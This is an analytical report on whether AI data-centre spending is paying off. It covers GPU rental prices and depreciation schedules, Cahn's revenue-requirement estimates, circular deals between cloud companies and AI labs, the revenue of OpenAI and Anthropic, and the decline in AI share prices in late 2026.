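Older chips also remain useful for some work. Nvidia's newest linked systems are the most efficient for answering users' requests with the largest models, but SemiAnalysis found that the H100 can still be the best value for some training work. New systems often need more power and cooling than an older data centre can supply, so an owner may not be able to install them there. But where the building can support them and electricity is scarce, owners have a reason to replace old chips, because newer ones do more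 computing with the same power.

The A100, which came before the H100, has lost much of its value, but the claim that these chips would be worthless after three years was wrong. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020, and Zeoli found it renting for $1.02 to $1.58 six years later. That is a fall of about 18% a year, though it compares Amazon's launch price with prices in a wider market. The A100 still earns around three times its running cost, and in August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029.

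The shortage did not keep prices up for all chips. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracked median posted rental prices from October 2024 to November 2026. The median for the group that includes the A100 and H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are rough because the models on offer change from month to month.

The most pessimistic comparison is with Bitcoin mining. *Depreciation* points out that miners spread the cost of their machines over five years when the machines' economic life was about 16 months, and *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026) repeats the comparison. A mining machine is no longer worth running once its coins don't cover its electricity, and the same is true of a GPU once its rental income doesn't. However, Bitcoin issues new coins on a fixed schedule, so faster machines take coins from slower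 ones, whereas demand for AI can grow along with the supply of chips. In 2026, demand grew faster than supply.

An H100 bought in June 2024 would recover its cost around the beginning of 2027, after two and a half years, if customers paid for every hour. This estimate uses Zeoli's $40,000 purchase price and running costs, and assumes that the owner signed a new one-year contract each summer at SemiAnalysis's midpoint price. If customers paid for only 70% of the hours, the chip would take about three and a half years to recover its cost, assuming rents held at their April 2026 level. Neither figure includes interest. The investment is unspectacular, but much better than Cahn's readers would have expected.

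### How long the accounts say a chip lasts

A company that buys a server usually spreads the cost evenly, as an expense, over the years it expects to use the machine, a method called straight-line depreciation. The longer that period, the higher the profit in the early years. The Economist, which *Depreciation* quotes, listed the changes that the largest buyers had made to that period by September 2025.

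| Company | Assumed server life before | After | Year of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 years | 6 years | 2022 |
| Alphabet | 4 years | 6 years | 2023 |
| Amazon | 5 years | 6 years | 2024 |
| Oracle | 5 years | 6 years | 2024 |
| Meta | 5 years | 5.5 years | 2025 |

Amazon then went back to a five-year useful life for some of its equipment, which it said would reduce its 2025 operating profit by $700 million, or about 1%. Microsoft lengthened its schedule when the AI boom had barely begun, so it can hardly have been trying to hide the boom's cost. But a schedule based on ordinary servers may be too long for AI chips.

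In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, accused the big technology companies of depreciating their computing equipment over too many years. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and argued that Nvidia's 12- to 18-month product cycle shortens the useful life of each generation of chips.

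Zeoli estimated the cash that an H100 bought in late 2023 would bring in after running costs, using actual rents for the first three years and a constant rent afterwards. The table compares the chip's yearly profit assuming a six-year life, with depreciation of $6,667 a year, and a three-year life, with depreciation of $13,333 a year.

| Year | Cash after running costs | Profit, six-year life | Profit, three-year life |
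|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $25,800 | $19,200 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $11,100 | $4,500 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $8,000 | $1,400 |
| 4 to 6, each year | $12,000 | $5,300 | $12,000 |

Total profit over the six years is about $61,000 either way. Depreciating the chip over three years instead of six lowers profit by $6,667 in each of the first three years and raises it by the same amount in each of the next three. Burry worries that chips won't stay in use for those later years. If the company had to scrap the chip after year three, it would have reported $45,000 of profit by then under the six-year schedule and would have to write off $20,000 at once.

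The Economist calculated that three-year lives would take $780 billion off the combined market value of the five companies in the first table if investors kept paying the same multiple of profit. Investors might pay a higher multiple, because the change would not alter the cash the companies receive.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that A100s shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization", according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*. The evidence on wear supports her. Zeoli cites a US research cluster with 448 A100s and 608 H100s whose operators replaced six cards in all, less than 1% a year for either model. A widely quoted 9% failure rate comes from counting interruptions to a Meta training job, most of which did not require a new card.

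A chip in constant use can still earn very little if its rental price is low. Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, gave better evidence when she told Yahoo Finance that rents for certain older chips were rising. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026) replies to this kind of argument in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, writing that old chips which still work "do not prove the accounting is right". Their continued use also doesn't prove that they earned more than the cost of the capital invested in them.

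Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued both sides. In March 2025 he joked that once the new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. By September 2026 he was describing Nvidia's computing as a durable asset in high demand from renters. He was selling Blackwells when he made the first remark and answering doubts about the boom when he made the second, so neither is strong evidence. Rental prices are better evidence, and they contradicted his joke about Hoppers.

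Sternstein (2026), in the a16z newsletter *Charts of the Week*, used those rents to defend depreciating chips over six years. In October 2026 every chip in Ornn's data rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its rent had fallen steadily to zero over six years. Sternstein concedes that the A100 and H100 had spent more time below that six-year line than above it. Staying above the line is also too easy a test, because a chip is worth the rent it has yet to earn, and so loses value every year even if its rent never changes. A chip whose rent followed the line exactly would collect three quarters of its lifetime rent in the first three years, when its owner's accounts would still value it at half its cost.

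Zeoli thinks the accounts overstate profits even if six years is the right life. Zeoli's H100 brings in half its cash in the first two years, but straight-line depreciation charges only a third of its cost by then. An older method, sum-of-years-digits, would match the cash much more closely by charging 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21. In a fleet of constant size, both methods would give the same total, because straight-line depreciation would charge too little for new chips and too much for old ones. But these fleets are growing so fast that most of the chips are new. Zeoli estimates that depreciation takes 40% of the cash from a fleet of constant size and 29% from one growing by 75% a year. When growth slows, that extra margin will disappear even if no chips fail.

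Burry's specific charge looks weaker than it did in late 2025, since three-year-old H100s are still earning money. But chips bought in 2026 have to keep earning money until 2032 to justify a six-year life. Duprey notes that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage that keeps old chips in demand. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* argues that rents for older GPUs would be much lower without coding agents, and asks whether anyone selling computing knows what the next such use will be.

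## Whether revenue caught up with spending

Rents for computing stayed high in 2026 because AI companies were competing for it, but not all of them were paying for it out of customer revenue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, or about $2.09 spent for every dollar earned. Investors were covering the difference, and their money doesn't count toward Cahn's target, which includes only what customers pay.

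### Four totals and two companies

Cahn has published his calculation four times. The table compares each total with the revenue of OpenAI and of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Both companies' figures are run rates.

| Date | Revenue requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both, as share of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $200 billion | $1 billion | $0.09 billion (January 2024) | 0.5% |
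| June 2024 | $600 billion | $3.4 billion | between $0.09 and $1 billion | 0.6–0.7% |
| June 2025 | $840 billion | over $12 billion (later in 2025) | over $5 billion (later in 2025) | 2% |
| July 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $27 billion | $60 billion (rumoured) | 6% |

Anthropic's early figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the 2025 figures come from Cahn's *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*. OpenAI's $27 billion is an annual rate, calculated by multiplying its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 by four.

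A run rate can overstate a company's annual revenue, because the company can choose its best month to annualize. Anthropic's run rates have been roughly accurate so far. Fortune (2026) gave its run rate in May as $47 billion, and the company later reported revenue of $11.6 billion for April to June in a filing, equivalent to about $46 billion a year.

Between June 2024 and July 2026, the two companies' combined revenue grew about twentyfold, while the requirement grew two and a half times. This supports the optimistic view that revenue is catching up, but the gap between the requirement and their revenue also grew, from just under $600 billion to about $1.4 trillion.

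### Two routes to $1.5 trillion

Cahn calculated the July total in two ways. The first was his usual formula, four times Nvidia's expected data centre revenue, and the total implies that this revenue would be about $375 billion a year. For the second, he took forecasts that the hyperscalers would spend about $750 billion on data centres in 2026 and doubled that to allow for the 50% margin. The second method doesn't require an estimate of Nvidia's share of a data centre's cost, and it includes chips from other suppliers, but it omits the buildings and chips of smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

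He also put the lifetime revenue required for everything bought since ChatGPT came out at $3 trillion, roughly the sum of his four totals. Some news reports wrongly gave $1.5 trillion as the spending and $3 trillion as the revenue needed for 2026. Spending was half of $1.5 trillion, and the $3 trillion covers several years of purchases.

If the chips last five years, $3 trillion comes to about $600 billion a year once all of them are running. An annual target of $600 billion, which headlines wrongly reported in 2024, would therefore have been about right two years later.

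### The latest quarter

Spending kept rising after July. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia reported its own sales for the three months to 25 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took Anthropic's revenue from the company's IPO prospectus.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Change on a year earlier |
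|---|---|---|
| Capex of four hyperscalers | over $210 billion | up 84% |
| Nvidia data centre revenue | $107.6 billion | up 110% |
| Anthropic revenue | $17 billion | about 12 times as much |
| OpenAI revenue | $10 billion | almost 3 times as much |

By Cahn's formula, customers must eventually pay $4 for every $1 of Nvidia's data centre sales. In this quarter, the two labs took in 25 cents for every $1 of those sales. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because other companies also sell AI and chips delivered in October will generate revenue for years. Still, Nvidia's net profit for the quarter, $65.3 billion, was more than twice the two labs' combined revenue.

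Based on Nvidia's quarterly sales, the revenue required is now about $1.7 trillion, having passed Cahn's figure of $1.5 trillion within five months. Calculating from hyperscaler spending gives almost the same result if that spending stays at $210 billion a quarter for a year. Nvidia expects about $130 billion of total revenue in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If data centres again make up 93% of that total, the revenue required rises to about $1.9 trillion.

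The hyperscaler figure is rough and could be too high or too low. Amazon's $78.7 billion of capex includes warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of it. Meta will lease some data centres in which it owns a 20% share, so part of what it pays for them may never appear as capex.

In 2024 some of Goldman's analysts were reassured by the builders' wealth, but the builders now have less cash to spare. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capex) over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash in the third quarter than they generated. Fitzgerald still thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

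### The "final surge" and the placeholders

Cahn wrongly forecast in 2024 that Nvidia's B100 generation would bring a last surge in demand. Nvidia's data centre revenue was about $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025, well into that generation, and more than doubled over the next year. By the end of that year, Nvidia had begun shipping the next generation, Vera Rubin. In July 2026 Cahn acknowledged that spending had sped up again and attributed this to AI agents that can work on long tasks.

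His placeholders for the big technology companies, $10 billion a year each, are harder to judge, and the companies' third-quarter results don't show whether they were too generous. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported strong cloud growth at both companies, but cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and databases. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says customers who invest in AI also buy more of these other services. If he is right, some of the return on AI is in the ordinary cloud business. The evidence from Meta is clearer, since Fitzgerald quotes it as saying that its Muse models will be profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale", so they evidently weren't profitable yet.

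Cahn's placeholders missed Anthropic. They spread AI revenue over a dozen big companies and gave no separate figure for the startup, which was earning $68 billion a year by late 2026. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose run rate was about $50 billion, exceeded the $100 billion that Cahn assumed for the whole industry in 2024.

### Counting a dollar twice

Adding up AI revenue across companies can overstate how much customers spend, because the same money can be counted more than once. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $100 for Claude, and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of that for computing. Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and Amazon reports $60, for a total of $160, but the bank paid only $100. The revenue Cahn says is required must come from end customers, so only the bank's $100 counts toward it.

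A cloud company's investment in an AI lab can also come back to it as revenue. If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computers, Amazon reports $5 billion of sales even though no end customer has paid anything. People call such arrangements circular deals. In practice, a lab also has money from customers and other investors, so outsiders can't trace which dollar paid which bill. But cloud companies do fund the labs that buy from them. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 included $15 billion from hyperscalers, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Amazon also recorded gains of about $50.5 billion that quarter as the value of its investment rose, far more than Anthropic had earned in its entire history.

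Circular money of this kind inflates the cloud companies' revenue much more than the labs', which is a reason to measure demand by what the labs earn from their customers rather than by cloud sales. Lab revenue is also an imperfect measure. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Some of the labs' customers are also startups that pay for AI with venture capital and resell it in their own products.

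Circular deals also make the companies depend on one another. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. That is thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Its computing suppliers can count on that money only if Anthropic grows several times larger or keeps finding investors. Several of those suppliers are also its competitors and customers, according to a report in The Register quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

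### Has AI earned the $600 billion?

Cahn claimed in 2024 that one year of equipment purchases needed to bring in $600 billion in revenue over the life of the equipment. Enough time has passed to check progress toward that total, at least for the two labs. The table shows their estimated revenue from July 2024 to September 2026.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | $2 billion | $0.3 billion |
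| 2025 | $12 billion | $4.5 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $22.4 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Total | about $36 billion | about $38 billion |

Anthropic's figures for the first nine months of 2025 and for 2026 come from its filings, and the rest are estimates from run rates. OpenAI's figures up to the end of 2025 assume steady growth between the few data points in news reports. These estimates could be off by a few billion dollars, which would make little difference to the result.

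The two labs had earned about $74 billion by September 2026, or 12% of $600 billion. If the $600 billion is spread evenly over a five-year life starting in mid-2024, revenue would have reached $270 billion by then, and the labs had earned a little over a quarter of that. Adding Cahn's placeholder figures for everyone else, about $97 billion a year, raises the total to $291 billion, slightly ahead of schedule, so whether revenue caught up depends almost entirely on those placeholders.

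Even without the placeholders, the target could still be met. The two labs would need to average about $191 billion a year from October 2026 to mid-2029, up from their third-quarter pace of $108 billion. Anyone who doubts that AI will ever earn $600 billion now has to explain why growth would nearly stop.

However, this test counts all the revenue toward one year's chips. By 2026 the labs were earning much of their revenue on chips bought later, and those chips have to be paid for too. If the hyperscalers do spend a trillion dollars in 2027, Cahn's method adds another $2 trillion in required revenue, for a cumulative total of about $5 trillion. Spread over five years, that is roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

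The labs' combined revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that quarterly rate, it would reach $1 trillion a year by early 2028, only slightly late. If it instead doubled every year, which would be extraordinary for almost any other business, it would reach that level around the end of 2029, and that might not be enough.

Revenue growth already shows signs of slowing. Anthropic's fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, wrote that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. These figures come from anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report and cover only two months. OpenAI told Forlini that the run rate of its business with other companies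 had doubled in the third quarter.

Cahn's formula assumes that half of what customers pay is enough to cover the data centres. OpenAI's revenue did not cover even its operating costs, and Bloomberg attributed part of its growth to aggressive price cuts. Anthropic came much closer, with an operating loss of $567 million and a 15% profit margin by its own adjusted measure, which leaves out stock pay and charitable charges. The margin had fallen from 19% a quarter earlier, which Anthropic blamed on the expensive computing it had to rent at short notice. It also said price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. High rents benefit the owners of GPUs, but here they reduced the profits of the companies that must eventually repay the investment.

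### How the arguments moved

Cahn became more sceptical in 2025, though he later became less so. Companies were discussing data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power, and he wrote that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the spending proposed for the coming decade. He thought progress had slowed while companies kept spending as though it had sped up. In his view, Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were betting on AGI, while Microsoft and Amazon seemed to be concentrating on getting customers to use AI.

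The slowdown Cahn described didn't last. By July 2026 he wrote that AI coding had made the path from data centres to revenue clearer, and that everyone should "stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth. AllMind lists his firm, Sequoia, among the leaders of Anthropic's May funding round, so the firm has a stake in that growth, but the revenue reported in filings supports his view. Coding agents produced tens of billions of dollars of demand, and nobody had to settle whether they were AGI first. However, his 2025 argument was about much larger data centres than the ones now running, and it hasn't been tested yet.

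On 30 November, in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) called the capex boom unsustainable and circular but said the fundamentals of AI had never been stronger. As evidence of this strength, he cited AI's ability to design chips and circuit boards, help with advanced battery research and produce games that people play for hours a day. He gave no revenue for any of these, and one of his examples, the battery company Form Energy, is a Sequoia investment.

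In 2024, Cahn thought founders would gain from overbuilding because computing would be cheap, but he later warned that startups were in danger. Software companies survived the 2022 downturn by cutting staff, he wrote, whereas AI startups have few staff and spend almost everything on GPUs, so many will have to raise money at much lower valuations or go bankrupt.

In June 2026 Jim Covello, Goldman's best-known sceptic, conceded that he had underestimated how many consumers would adopt AI. But he said that returns on the investment were further away.

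By then, the optimists were basing their case on the shortage. In *AI泡沫破了吗？*, 鲍 reported on an October podcast in which four technology investors agreed that the market's troubles were not the start of a bubble bursting. Ben Horowitz of a16z said Jassy had told him that supply would not return to normal before the end of 2028. David Sacks pointed out that CoreWeave says it recovers the cost of its equipment in 2.5 years, while its typical contract runs for five. He said he would get nervous if the payback period grew longer.

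On the same podcast, Chamath Palihapitiya said that the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied about a 55% chance of one within five years. Such prices overstate the real chance because sellers charge extra for taking the risk. But a short payback doesn't rule out a high risk of default. CoreWeave had about $35 billion of debt and needed to finance a similar amount again, and it sells computing at fixed prices while its borrowing costs rise. The 2.5-year payback also shows only that CoreWeave's customers are paying, and a customer that is an AI lab still needs money from someone else to cover its bills.

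### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Cahn described days when chip shares moved by 10% and thought the fall was probably just beginning. According to Forlini, Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave 12% on 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic, which had gone public in November, was roughly flat that day and still 45% above its offer price.

This pattern fits Cahn's claim that "CapEx and AI are not the same thing", since investors were selling the companies that build and equip data centres while keeping Anthropic, which sells AI. The evidence is weak because Anthropic had been trading for only a few weeks and Nvidia had other problems, including a Senate hearing the day before where its founder, Jensen Huang, testified. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, interest rates and fear, and can't show whether a data centre bought in 2024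 will pay for itself. But they affect whether AI companies can keep buying computing before their revenue arrives. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, and Forlini reported that it was struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering its price, though it had $130 billion on its balance sheet.
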